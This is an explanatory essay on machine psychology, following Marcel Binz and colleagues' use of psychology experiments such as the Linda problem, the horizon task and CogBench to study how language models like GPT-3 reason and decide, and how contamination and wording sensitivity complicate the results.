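# Marcel Binz on What Psychology Experiments Can and Cannot Reveal About Language Models

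## Why test a language model like a participant in a psychology experiment?

Marcel Binz is a cognitive scientist who heads the Core Cognition research group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany. He studies the human mind by building language models that imitate people. He also studies language models by giving them behavioural experiments that psychologists designed for people, a practice called machine psychology. An early example is *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023), which tested a model from OpenAI. Binz and his coauthor Eric Schulz released it as a preprint in June 2022, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in February 2023.

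Binz trained in both psychology and machine learning, with a bachelor's degree in cognitive science from Tübingen, a master's in machine learning from Stockholm and a doctorate in psychology from Marburg. In February 2021 he joined Schulz's group at the Max Planck Institute as a postdoc, and the GPT-3 study dates from his time there. In December 2023 he moved to Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, as deputy head of its Institute of Human-Centered AI. While there he led the consortium of more than 40 researchers that built Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in experiments. By November 2026 he was back in Tübingen with his own group, and he said in an interview with the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, *An AI Agent Never Gets Bored*, that he hardly writes code himself any more.

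Binz became interested in language models in 2022 because they could do so many different things. "You could ask them about anything, and they would do something sensible," he told The New York Times (2025). This range lets a language model take part in almost any experiment that can be put into words, unlike earlier programs, which were each built for one job.

### What a language model is, and how it can be a participant

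A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. It writes by picking one according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities come from a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer's software repeatedly makes small changes to these numbers so that the network predicts real text better. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and books.

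A model with only this training is a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, and the most likely continuation of a question may be an answer or another question. Developers therefore add post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant or into a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. One common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that people prefer. The distinction matters to psychologists because a pattern in a model's answers may come from the way people write or from what a developer later rewarded. Binz and Schulz describe GPT-3 as a system taught only to predict words, and they point to that kind of learning to explain what it did badly.

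The experiment is simple to run on a language model. A human participant reads instructions, sees some options and presses a key. Binz and Schulz wrote the instructions and options as text, sent the text to GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface and recorded the continuation as the response. They mostly set the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters into the choice of words, to zero, so that the same text always produced the same response. Some experiments ran over many trials, with the results of earlier choices included in the text. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout such a session, but its choices can still improve as the record grows, which researchers call in-context learning.

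It isn't obvious whether the result is data from one participant or from many. GPT-3 is a single model, as Binz and Schulz point out, but it was trained to continue text written by many different people. They raise the question but don't answer it.

### What a score leaves out

Researchers usually evaluate a language model by scoring it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Binz and Schulz had two complaints about relying on these scores. The latest models already scored above the human level on most tasks in the standard benchmarks, so researchers learned less and less from each new high score. The scores also show whether a model solved a problem, but not how it did so.

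They rightly call the complaint about the "how" the more important of the two, because a benchmark that has become too easy can always be replaced with a harder one, but the harder one still yields only a score, which doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Two pupils might both get full marks on the seven times table, one by memorizing it and the other by working out each product. A longer test on the same table wouldn't distinguish them, but a single question from outside it, such as 7 × 23, probably would. The teacher could then also predict which pupil will cope with next year's syllabus.

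Psychologists have spent decades writing questions of that kind because they cannot directly observe how a participant reaches an answer. Binz writes in *Max Planck Research Group Leader*, his application for a post at the institute, that cognitive scientists "have already been trying to understand another immensely complex system for decades". One design, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, uses pairs of gambles. Both gambles in a pair offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, but one is described in terms of gains and the other in terms of losses. A person who attends only to the outcomes will make the same choice in both. If the choice changes with the wording, the experimenter can learn something about how that person decides from the difference between the two answers, even if neither is wrong. Such measures are behavioural metrics, which describe how a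 participant does a task, for instance how far the participant explores unfamiliar options before settling on one.

Psychology and computer science both use total scores and diagnostic tests. Psychologists' intelligence quotient has the same limits as any other total score. Machine-learning researchers had built diagnostic datasets well before GPT-3 to expose how a trained system solves its task, and they often found methods that nobody expected. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) acknowledge both points in *Machine Psychology*. They add that large language models have weakened the older routine of training a system on one part of a dataset and testing it on a part held back. When the training text is drawn from the whole internet, it is hard to be sure that anything has been held back. Developers also trained these models to predict text and then found that they could do other things,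 such as learn a new task from a few examples. Researchers would learn little about these unplanned abilities by testing the models on held-back text.

### The horse that could do arithmetic

Binz and Schulz use the story of a horse to illustrate the danger of trusting a good performance. In 1904, as they tell it, sixteen academics from the Prussian Academy of Sciences signed a statement that a horse called Clever Hans could solve mathematical problems at a human level. Another scientist, Oskar Pfungst, needed years of systematic investigation to prove that the horse was only reacting to the people watching it.

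The horse did give correct answers, but the academics explained them wrongly. More correct answers would not have revealed the mistake, because a horse that calculates and a horse that watches its audience will both succeed while the audience knows the answer. The two explanations make different predictions only when nobody the horse can see knows the answer, so an investigator has to create that situation on purpose. A horse that calculates should then still succeed, while one that watches its audience should fail.

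Binz and Schulz wanted language models to get the same treatment. At the time, some commentators thought the models were sentient or generally intelligent, while others dismissed them as "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by statistical likelihood without grasping their meaning. A model has no audience to watch, but its training data can help it as an onlooker would, because the data may already contain the test question along with the usual reply. The presence of a test item, or something close to it, in the training data is called contamination.

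Binz gave an example when the GPT-3 study came out. The Linda problem is a vignette (a short written scenario followed by a question) about a politically engaged woman. Most people judge a description of her with an added detail to be more likely than the same description without it, although an added detail can never make a description more likely. GPT-3 gave the same wrong answer. Binz suggested in the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *GPT-3's Artificial Intelligence from a Psychologist’s Point of View* (2023) that the model "may happen to know what people typically reply to this question", which would explain its answer without a humanlike habit of thought.

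A language model is harder to test than the horse in one respect. An investigator can send the onlookers out of the stable, but nobody outside the company can remove a famous question from a finished model. The psychologist therefore has to ask questions that the training text is unlikely to contain. Binz and Schulz did this with generated tasks, which are experiments of many trials in which a program produces new trials each time. Binz and other colleagues later assembled a larger set of experiments for comparing models, called CogBench.

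### What follows from a behaviour

The GPT-3 study applied these ideas without setting out general rules, which *Machine Psychology* later provided. Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart had introduced the term in a paper he wrote alone in March 2023. The August 2024 version was rewritten with seven more authors, several of them at Google DeepMind. Hagendorff and Ishita Dasgupta conceived it and wrote the first drafts, and Binz was among those who filled out the sections. The paper is therefore only partly his, though he describes it in his application as the conceptual groundwork for the field.

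The method starts with a hypothesis about some construct X, meaning an ability or inner representation that nobody can observe directly, such as a grasp of cause and effect. Its central rule is that the researcher must design an experiment in which a system with X would show behaviour Y and a system without X would show a different behaviour, Z. If both would show Y, the experiment cannot distinguish them.

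Hagendorff and colleagues then ask whether seeing Y reliably implies X. It does so only if the researcher has ruled out other explanations for Y by using controls, which are comparison conditions where a rival explanation predicts a different result. They note that much of experimental psychology has consisted of finding the right controls. Some of the rival explanations for a language model's behaviour are unusual. A model may favour whatever is near the end of the prompt, or answers made of words that were common in its training data. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore recommend rewording any borrowed test, changing its characters and the order of events, and shuffling the answer options across many runs. They also recommend using batteries of varied prompts, since a slight change in a single prompt can alter the output considerably.

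The converse question is whether the absence of Y shows the absence of X. Here they borrow a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, what someone can do in principle, and performance, what that person does on a given occasion. People make mistakes on easy sums and speak in broken sentences, but nobody concludes that they lack arithmetic or grammar. A language model may likewise fail because of how the researcher asked. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved the reasoning of the models of that period, and a multiple-choice format could make results worse by inviting a short reply with no working.

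Probability theory shows how the two questions fit together. A later chapter by Palminteri, in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, proposes a Bayesian framework for inferring things from behaviour, one meant to apply to any kind of system. Bayes' rule itself, in the form of odds, reads:

P(X | Y) / P(not X | Y) = (P(Y | X) / P(Y | not X)) × (P(X) / P(not X))

The left side gives the odds that the system has X once the researcher has seen Y. The last fraction gives the odds beforehand. Suppose these are even, and that a system with X would show Y nine times in ten. If a system without X would also show Y six times in ten, perhaps because the answer is in its training data, then seeing Y raises the probability of X only from 50 to 60 per cent. A good control that cuts the six to one raises it to 90 per cent. Now suppose that the model fails the well-controlled test. The probability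 of X drops to 10 per cent. But if the prompt is so awkward that even a system with X would show Y only half the time, the same failure leaves the probability at about 36 per cent. (The figures are invented; real ones are hard to come by.)

The appeal to competence can be used to excuse any failure. A researcher who blames the prompt every time has made the claim about X immune to evidence. Blaming the prompt is justified only as far as there is reason to think that it would make a capable system fail. The researcher can test that reason by changing the prompt to remove the supposed problem and running the experiment again.

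Hagendorff and colleagues doubt that self-reports are reliable even in people, which is a reason to test a language model's behavior rather than simply ask it about itself. Models' answers to questionnaires about personality, morality or mental disorders change so readily with the prompt that other researchers have used one model, prompted in different ways, to stand in for groups of people with different opinions. Each answer describes the model under one set of instructions, so it is poor evidence of a lasting trait. Such answers can still show how the model responds by default and how easily a user can steer it.

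### Behaviour or machinery

Researchers can also study a language model by examining its internals. A neural network's owner can read every number in it, which isn't possible with a brain, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its parameters and the activity they produce. Hagendorff and colleagues see value in both approaches and give several reasons to study behaviour. Users encounter a model through its behaviour, which is often too complex to predict from what researchers currently understand of the internals. Behavioural methods also work as well on very large models as on small ones, and outsiders can apply them to commercial models whose developers keep the internals secret.

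Most of these reasons are matters of convenience, and they would weaken if interpretability improved or companies opened their models. Hagendorff and colleagues also make a more fundamental argument. Psychologists usefully explain people's conduct by beliefs, habits and intentions without being able to match each of these to particular nerve cells. Hagendorff and colleagues think psychological terms can be similarly useful for language models when an account of the network alone fails to make sense of a pattern in the answers. They also warn that such terms carry over expectations about humans, and that the mechanism behind "reasoning" in a model differs from the one in a brain. The argument is sound, but a term like "reasoning" is justified if it helps predict what the model will do in a new situation, and experiments have to show this case by case.

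Binz combines psychology experiments with methods that look inside a model. His application lists a joint paper that used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into parts that a person can interpret, to look for a known learning method inside language models. He planned to use the same tool on Centaur because, as he concedes in his grant proposal *Modeling the Integrated minD At Scale*, Centaur predicts human choices with high accuracy but gives "limited insight into the underlying cognitive processes".

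## What do classic test questions show when the model may already know them?

Binz and Schulz opened their GPT-3 study with twelve vignettes about judgement and reasoning, many of them famous. They scored each reply on whether it was correct and on whether it was human-like, which meant either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. GPT-3 got six right, and all twelve replies counted as human-like. A flawless reasoner would also have scored twelve for human-likeness, so GPT-3's six errors are more informative than that total. Each was a mistake that people often make. Where a problem offered only the correct option and the popular mistake, Binz and Schulz added a third option that was neither, so that GPT-3 could go wrong in some other way.

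The extra option in the Linda problem was that Linda belongs to the National Rifle Association. GPT-3 did not choose it and made the usual human mistake of rating Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

The cab problem concerns a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85 per cent of the cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness who identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time reports a blue cab. People tend to forget how rare blue cabs are and to trust the witness's 80 per cent. Bayes' rule gives a much lower figure:

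P(blue | witness reports blue) = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

GPT-3 answered 0.4.

In psychologist Peter Wason's card task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, so the answer is A and 7. Most people choose A and 4, but GPT-3 chose correctly.

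The bat-and-ball question is one of three in the Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball costs b, then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs five cents. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer of ten cents, and it also gave the tempting wrong answers to the other two questions.

GPT-3 did better than most people on the cab and card problems but made the same mistakes as people on the Linda and bat-and-ball problems. Writing about these problems usually gives both the solution and the common mistake, so a model could have learned either. The card problem in the appendix to Binz and Schulz's preprint describes cards with a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other, but then shows cards with letters on them. GPT-3 still gave the textbook answer, as it would if it were recalling the puzzle, although a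 person who ignored the error would do the same.

### Altering the famous problems

Binz and Schulz then changed some of the vignettes slightly. They asked for the probability that the cab in the accident was black, in a city whose cabs are all green or blue. GPT-3 answered 20 per cent, which is the witness's error rate in the text. When they listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K, although a K cannot break a rule about vowels. When they wrote that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat, which is impossible, GPT-3 still priced the ball at ten cents.

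GPT-3 correctly answered a set of questions about which of several pills could have killed a man. When Binz and Schulz rewrote the problem with coloured objects that make a box emit a sound, GPT-3 first answered that a green object alone would set off the box, then that it would not.

They classed these errors as unlike human ones, but they report no human answers to the altered problems. A hurried person might well read "more than the bat" as a misprint and answer the question the writer seemed to intend. The comparison with people is therefore weaker here than for the original twelve.

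In their preprint, Binz and Schulz asked whether GPT-3 could pass as a human participant and concluded that the vignettes alone gave no reason to think so. They could not tell from the vignettes whether the model was reasoning successfully or repeating its training data, so they turned to generated tasks.

### Memory and wording are separate problems

Their altered vignettes support two objections that people often confuse. A model may have learned its answer from training data, which is contamination, or it may change its answer when the question is presented differently, which is sensitivity to wording. Either problem can occur without the other. A model might have absorbed the Linda problem so thoroughly that it gives the same answer however a researcher phrases the question, while another might change its answer to a wholly new problem when the options swap places. In *Machine Psychology*,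 Hagendorff and colleagues recommend rewording questions to guard against contamination and using batteries of varied prompts to guard against sensitivity.

Researchers can alter a famous problem in two ways to separate memory from reasoning. They can change its surface details but keep its logic, so the right answer stays the same. A model that reasons should still find that answer, but one that relies on recognizing the text may not. They can also change the logic so that the famous answer is wrong, while leaving the surface details alone. A model that relies on memory should then give the famous answer anyway.

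By this standard, the bat question is Binz and Schulz's best evidence that GPT-3 was answering from memory, because it gave the stock reply after the question had been changed so that the reply no longer fit. The reordered cards show only that an irrelevant detail affected GPT-3's answer. GPT-3 is very unlikely to have learned that answer, "A and K", from discussions of the puzzle, since it is neither the correct answer nor the popular mistake.

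Both tests rely on the altered problem being no harder than the original. If the alteration adds a reasoning step, a model may fail the new problem even if it solved the original by reasoning.

### Why models fail a changed false-belief test

That assumption became important in a dispute over theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had given GPT-3.5 the false-belief tests that psychologists use with children, and reported that it performed like a nine-year-old. In one test, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99 per cent probability of being the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

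Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, kept the story but made the label irrelevant. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent. The probability was 98 per cent when Sam could not read, 97 per cent when a trusted friend had told her about the popcorn, and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In a second story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John would expect the cat in the basket, but it gave the same answer about Mark, who had moved the cat, with a probability of 99 per cent.

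Ullman also found that a tiny change to a prompt could apparently reverse the model's answer. A second question about the transparent bag asked what Sam, who was delighted to find the bag, loves eating. GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, the correct answer, over chocolate by 58 per cent to 36. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite. As far as Ullman could tell, an accidental double space in the earlier prompt had made "chocolate" the more likely word.

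He argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should say it has learned 99 per cent of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it had memorized the small ones. The analogy is persuasive when nothing else explains the failure. But a pupil who can multiply might also get 213 × 261 wrong by forgetting to carry a digit, so a teacher would check the working before deciding whether the pupil understood the method.

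Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the missing step by adding a few words at a time. In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right in only 20 per cent of runs, so it systematically followed the label.

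Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference. Adding that Anna then looks at the container raised GPT-4's score to 40 per cent, and adding that she looks at it "and recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90. GPT-3.5 reached only 54 per cent with the second addition. Two controls tested other explanations for GPT-4's improvement. With a sentence of the same length, in which Anna recognizes what the label says, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent, so the extra text between the label and the question explained little. It scored 56 per cent when she "visualizes" the contents, so merely mentioning her mental state was not enough either.

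This is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4 recognized a stock test and returned the stock answer, since every version still contained the stock test. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match patterns but lack a robust, humanlike theory of mind. However, once their helpful sentence states that Anna recognized the ice cream, the model has little left to work out about her beliefs. Ullman counts reasoning about what others can perceive as part of theory of mind. On that view, GPT-4 still failed at theory of mind, though its failure was more specific than his results had suggested.

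*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, says GPT-4's training data probably included the published theory-of-mind tests, so its human-level scores on them may have come from memorization. Spelling out the missing inference does not settle whether they did.

### The errors that disappeared

New items avoid part of this problem. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 200 items and gave them to 455 people and ten OpenAI models. They modelled 150 of the items on the three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. The other 50 contained a hidden false assumption, like the well-known question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah).

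The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. Larger models increasingly gave the tempting wrong answer. A late version of GPT-3 gave it on 80 per cent of the reflection items, compared with 55 per cent for people, and was correct on only 5 per cent. But ChatGPT was correct on 59 per cent when based on GPT-3.5 and 96 per cent when based on GPT-4, compared with 38 per cent for people. The late GPT-3 detected 18 per cent of the false assumptions, and the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT detected 88 per cent.

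Part of the explanation is that the ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working. But when the researchers told them to give only a short answer, the GPT-4 version's accuracy fell from 95 to 88 per cent, and the other version's did not change significantly.

*Machine Psychology* allows for two explanations of the change. The newer models may reason better, or their developers may have trained them on such problems. Since the items were new, the models could not have memorized these exact questions, but they could have learned a formula. Every item modelled on the bat and ball can be solved by subtracting the price difference from the total and halving the result. The researchers showed that a model can pick this up easily. When they put 30 solved examples in the prompt of the late version of GPT-3, its accuracy on these items rose from zero to 78 per cent.

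A question for which the formula gives the wrong answer would help separate the two readings. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, rather than $1.00 more than the ball. The ball then costs ten cents, but a model that applied the formula would answer five. The questions with false assumptions already offer some evidence of this kind, because no single formula solves them and ChatGPT improved on them too. But a general habit of checking the premises might be enough to produce that improvement. Telling the late version of GPT-3 to look for invalid assumptions tripled its score, from 18 to 54 per cent.

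Not every model of that period erred as people do. The 2024 paper *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* found that most wrong answers did not follow a known human bias. Humanlike errors were most common in GPT-3.5, where they made up only 21.7 per cent of responses.

More recent results on Wason's cards continue the trend towards correct answers. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with people in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models were significantly more accurate than people in every combination of model and language except ChatGPT in Russian. On questions about how common certain words are, their answers varied with the language and the model. Success on such a famous puzzle is weak evidence of reasoning, but ChatGPT's result in Russian is interesting because translating the puzzle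 doesn't change its logic.

### Shaming an elder and shaving him

Researchers have tested moral judgement with more items. Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Ratings can correlate closely and still differ. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), a team led by Matthew Grizzard compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations and found close correlations, but also clear gaps between ChatGPT's ratings and people's in 52 of the 60.

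Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of Dillion's scenarios and changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed greatly. For example, in a scenario where a man cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", they changed the phrase to "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times, with the same instructions and some example ratings. One was Centaur, which Binz's consortium trained on people's choices.

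| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the beard-cutter rose from −2.94 to +0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35), but GPT-4o-mini rated the two almost the same (3.86 and 3.81). Centaur, which Binz and his colleagues built from Llama, did no better than Llama, so its training on human choices did not help here.

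Schröder and colleagues infer that language models generalize to similar strings of words rather than to similar meanings. Their results support this well for the two OpenAI models. Llama and Centaur responded more to the rewording. The correlation between their original and reworded ratings did not differ significantly from the human correlation after correction for multiple tests, but a further analysis still found that their ratings shifted differently from people's.

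Some of the new scenarios are also so odd that the human average is a doubtful standard. In one, a person closes an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". In another, somebody helps a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection instead of across it. People still rated this favourably, at 1.76 on average, though their ratings varied widely. Some raters probably missed the changed word too. None of the four models was a reasoning model, and much stronger models have since appeared, so the figures can't be used to judge current systems.

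The study provides less evidence about contamination than about wording. Schröder and colleagues suspect that the original scenarios, or similar versions, were common in the training data, but they could not search it. Before the main test, they had rewritten every scenario in a standard form, so that "You see a man lashing his pony" became "Person X lashed his pony". The models still agreed almost perfectly with people, so verbatim recall is unlikely to explain the high correlations by itself. To find out how much familiarity contributed, a researcher would need new human ratings of scenarios that are either entirely new or have the same moral content in very different words.

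## What do newly generated tasks show about how a model decides?

To prevent GPT-3 from relying on remembered answers, Binz and Schulz gave it four generated tasks: choosing between gambles, finding the better of two slot machines, travelling in search of treasure, and reasoning about cause and effect. The slot machine task is the best example of how such tasks can reveal a model's strategy as well as its score.

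### Two slot machines

The experiment is the horizon task, which Robert Wilson and his colleagues introduced in 2014. The participant plays a series of short games, each with two slot machines whose payouts vary around unknown averages. The experimenter dictates the first four plays. The participant then makes either one or six free choices, knowing how many there will be, and tries to win as much as possible.

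Suppose machine F has paid $40, $44 and $42, and machine J has paid $38 once. F is the sensible pick with one choice left, but with six left, J is worth trying, because one payout is poor evidence of its average and the player could return to it five more times if it did well. Directed exploration means picking the less-known option to learn about it. In random exploration, the player chooses partly by chance and so sometimes picks the option that looks worse.

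The first free choice distinguishes directed from random exploration. If the player has seen three outcomes from one machine and one from the other, picking the machine seen once counts as directed exploration. If the player has seen two outcomes from each, picking the machine with the lower average counts as random exploration. Later choices are harder to interpret because the player's own earlier choices have determined which machine is better known.

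A player might also pick J out of a simple liking for novelty. The games with one free choice are the control, since new information has no use when the game is about to end. For the games with unequal information, Binz and Schulz fitted this formula:

P(less-known machine) = σ(w₁d + w₂h + w₃dh + b)

Here d is the average payout of the less-known machine minus that of the other, h is 1 for six free choices and 0 for one, b is a constant preference, and σ turns any number into a probability. A positive w₂ indicates directed exploration, because the player picks the less-known machine more often when later choices can benefit from the information. A similar formula tests random exploration in the games with equal information. There w₃ should be negative, because the difference in payouts should affect choices less when the game is long.

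People show both effects, and *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) confirmed them in data from 1,392 participants. GPT-3 showed neither effect, with a w₂ of −0.15 (standard error 0.27) and a w₃ of −0.02 (standard error 0.02). Binz and Schulz still credit it with rudimentary random exploration, because its choices depended on the difference in payouts. That is generous, since the choices of a player who never explored would also depend on that difference.

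GPT-3 nevertheless did better than people. Binz and Schulz measured regret, the expected payout of the best option minus that of the chosen one, so lower is better. GPT-3's regret averaged 2.72 and people's 3.24. The two did equally well in the short games. GPT-3 gained its advantage early in the long ones, where its first free choices had lower regret than people's. People then improved more and finished with slightly lower regret than GPT-3, but the difference was not significant. GPT-3 hardly searched at all, yet a researcher who saw only the overall averages might have concluded that it was better at searching than people.

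### The other three tasks

GPT-3 chose between gambles in more than 13,000 written problems. Its largest version did better than chance but worse than people, and three smaller versions did no better than chance. Binz and Schulz then tested GPT-3 for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people, and it showed three. It preferred a sure gain to a risky one worth slightly more, it chose differently when the wording presented the same outcomes as losses, and it gave more weight to a difference between two small probabilities than to an equal difference between larger ones.

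GPT-3 did not show the reflection effect, Kahneman and Tversky's term for people's tendency to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Binz and Schulz's paper gives this definition in reverse. GPT-3 also did not treat the gap between $10 and $20 as larger than the gap between $110 and $120, or change its preference when a gamble was presented in stages. Because it showed only some of the six biases, GPT-3 was neither a perfect calculator, which would have shown none, nor a perfect mimic of people, which would have shown them all.

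In the two-step task, the player boards a spaceship for planet X or planet Y. It reaches the chosen planet 70 per cent of the time and the other planet 30 per cent. There the player trades with one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Suppose the player boards for Y, lands on X and finds treasure. A model-free learner repeats whatever it did before a reward, so it boards for Y again. A model-based learner, which uses a model of how the environment works, boards for X because that is more likely to lead back to the treasure. People combine the two strategies. GPT-3 looked model-based: it became less likely to repeat its choice after a rare trip that brought treasure, and more likely to repeat it after a rare trip that brought nothing.

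Binz and Schulz took this as evidence of deliberate planning, but the wording of the task allows a simpler explanation. The record in the prompt mentions treasure soon after naming the planet where the ship landed, and the ships have the same names as the planets. A language model that merely associated treasure with the most recent planet name would also choose X. An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the ships different names from the planets.

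The causal task tests whether a participant treats observing something differently from causing it. GPT-3 read 20 observations of three substances, A, B and C, in wine casks. It then read either that A causes both B and C, or that B causes A, which causes C. GPT-3 had to predict how many of 20 new casks would contain C if somebody had found B in them, and how many if somebody had added B.

If A causes both B and C, finding B suggests that A is present, which makes C more likely, but adding B reveals nothing about A. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(C | B) is then greater than P(C | do(B)), where "do" means that somebody set B from outside. In the chain, B causes A and A causes C, whether B was found or added, so the two probabilities are equal. People's answers follow this pattern. GPT-3 made the same predictions for both structures, so Binz and Schulz consider its partly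 correct answers about the common cause accidental.

### What changed with the prompt

Binz and Schulz reran three of the tasks with different prompts, since small changes had altered GPT-3's answers to the vignettes. They wrote 12 versions of the gambles, varying the instruction, the currency and the option labels. In ten of them, GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people. In 12 versions of the horizon task, it always beat chance and beat people in 11. It never explored more at random when the game was longer. In a new version of the two-step task, about a musician on a magic carpet, GPT-3 again moved away from a choice that had led to a reward by the rare route. Its tendency to repeat a choice after the rare route had led to no reward was no longer statistically significant.

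GPT-3's strategy did change when the slot machines became investment funds, still labelled F and J. It then favoured the better-known option, whichever currency the prompt used. Binz and Schulz suggest that this could be a sensible response to the higher stakes of finance. They report no human results for the investment version, so it is unclear whether people would have become cautious too. The result also means that GPT-3's lack of directed exploration in the original casino experiment need not mean it is neutral towards lesser-known options in other settings.

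They did not vary the causal task, so the evidence for GPT-3's most complete failure comes from a single cover story. That is a serious gap, given how much the investment story had mattered.

### How new were the trials?

Binz and Schulz wrote that their generated tasks were "guaranteed to be not included in the training data". That claim is reasonable for the payouts in the horizon task, which were newly generated by a program, but too strong for the gambles, which came from a dataset that other researchers published in 2021. The test for biases also repeated Kahneman and Tversky's original analysis, so its problems were closer to vignettes than to new trials.

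The designs of all four tasks were also public. A model's training data might have included the advice to try the less-known option while many choices remain. But that advice would have made GPT-3 explore more, so it cannot explain why GPT-3 did not. Prior exposure is a more serious concern when a later model does explore, because the model may have learned the strategy from articles about the experiment. Even then, it would have to apply the advice to new numbers. As Binz and Schulz point out, nobody can beat chance in such a task without using the outcomes in the prompt.

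### From one model to 35

In a commentary in the same journal, *Probing the psychology of AI models*, Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) called the study an admirable first step but wished that Binz and Schulz had been able to explain why GPT-3 succeeded and failed when it did. They found this understandable, since behavioural scientists have run such experiments on people for over a century and still have much to learn.

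The objection is fair. The horizon task shows that GPT-3's low regret came from choosing options that already looked good, but it doesn't show what in GPT-3's size or training led it to play that way. A study of one family of models offers few comparisons that could help explain this.

A year later, *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) compared 35 language models on ten behavioural metrics drawn from seven experiments.

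| Experiment | What the participant does | Behavioural metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Judges which of two urns a ball came from | Weight on the initial odds; weight on the new evidence |
| Horizon task | Chooses between two slot machines after four dictated plays | Directed exploration; random exploration |
| Restless bandit | Chooses between two machines that swap averages, and rates each choice | Metacognition, or how well confidence matches accuracy |
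| Instrumental learning | Learns which machines pay in four casinos | Learning rate; optimism bias, or learning more from good surprises than bad ones |
| Two-step task | Travels to planets in search of treasure | Model-based learning |
| Temporal discounting | Chooses between money now and money later | Preference for the immediate sum |
| Balloon task | Inflates a balloon for money and loses it all if the balloon bursts | Risk-taking |

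CogBench's temporal discounting task uses a fixed list of questions, so not all of the benchmark is safe from contamination. Coda-Forno and colleagues scaled every metric so that 0 is random choice and 1 is the average person. They looked most closely at seven well-known models. GPT-4 and Claude-1 reached the human level on five of six performance metrics, but none of the seven was humanlike on most of the behavioural metrics.

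The horizon task produced much the same result as with GPT-3. Six of the seven models earned more than people did, most of them with little exploration of either kind. In the balloon task, LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version, which are the same model before and after further training, performed equally well but took opposite approaches to risk, a difference that can't be seen from scores alone. The models tended either never to inflate the balloon, which wins nothing, or never to stop, which loses everything.

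This goes some way towards meeting Shiffrin and Mitchell's objection. Across the 35 models, larger ones performed better and were more model-based, while the amount of training text and the inclusion of code had no clear effect. But larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways, and companies do not disclose some of the details that went into the analysis. The LLaMA-2 pair is better evidence about causes, because further training is all that separates the two. Even so, this does not identify which part of the training changed the model's attitude to risk. (Coda-Forno and colleagues also found an effect of RLHF on how closely models resemble people.)

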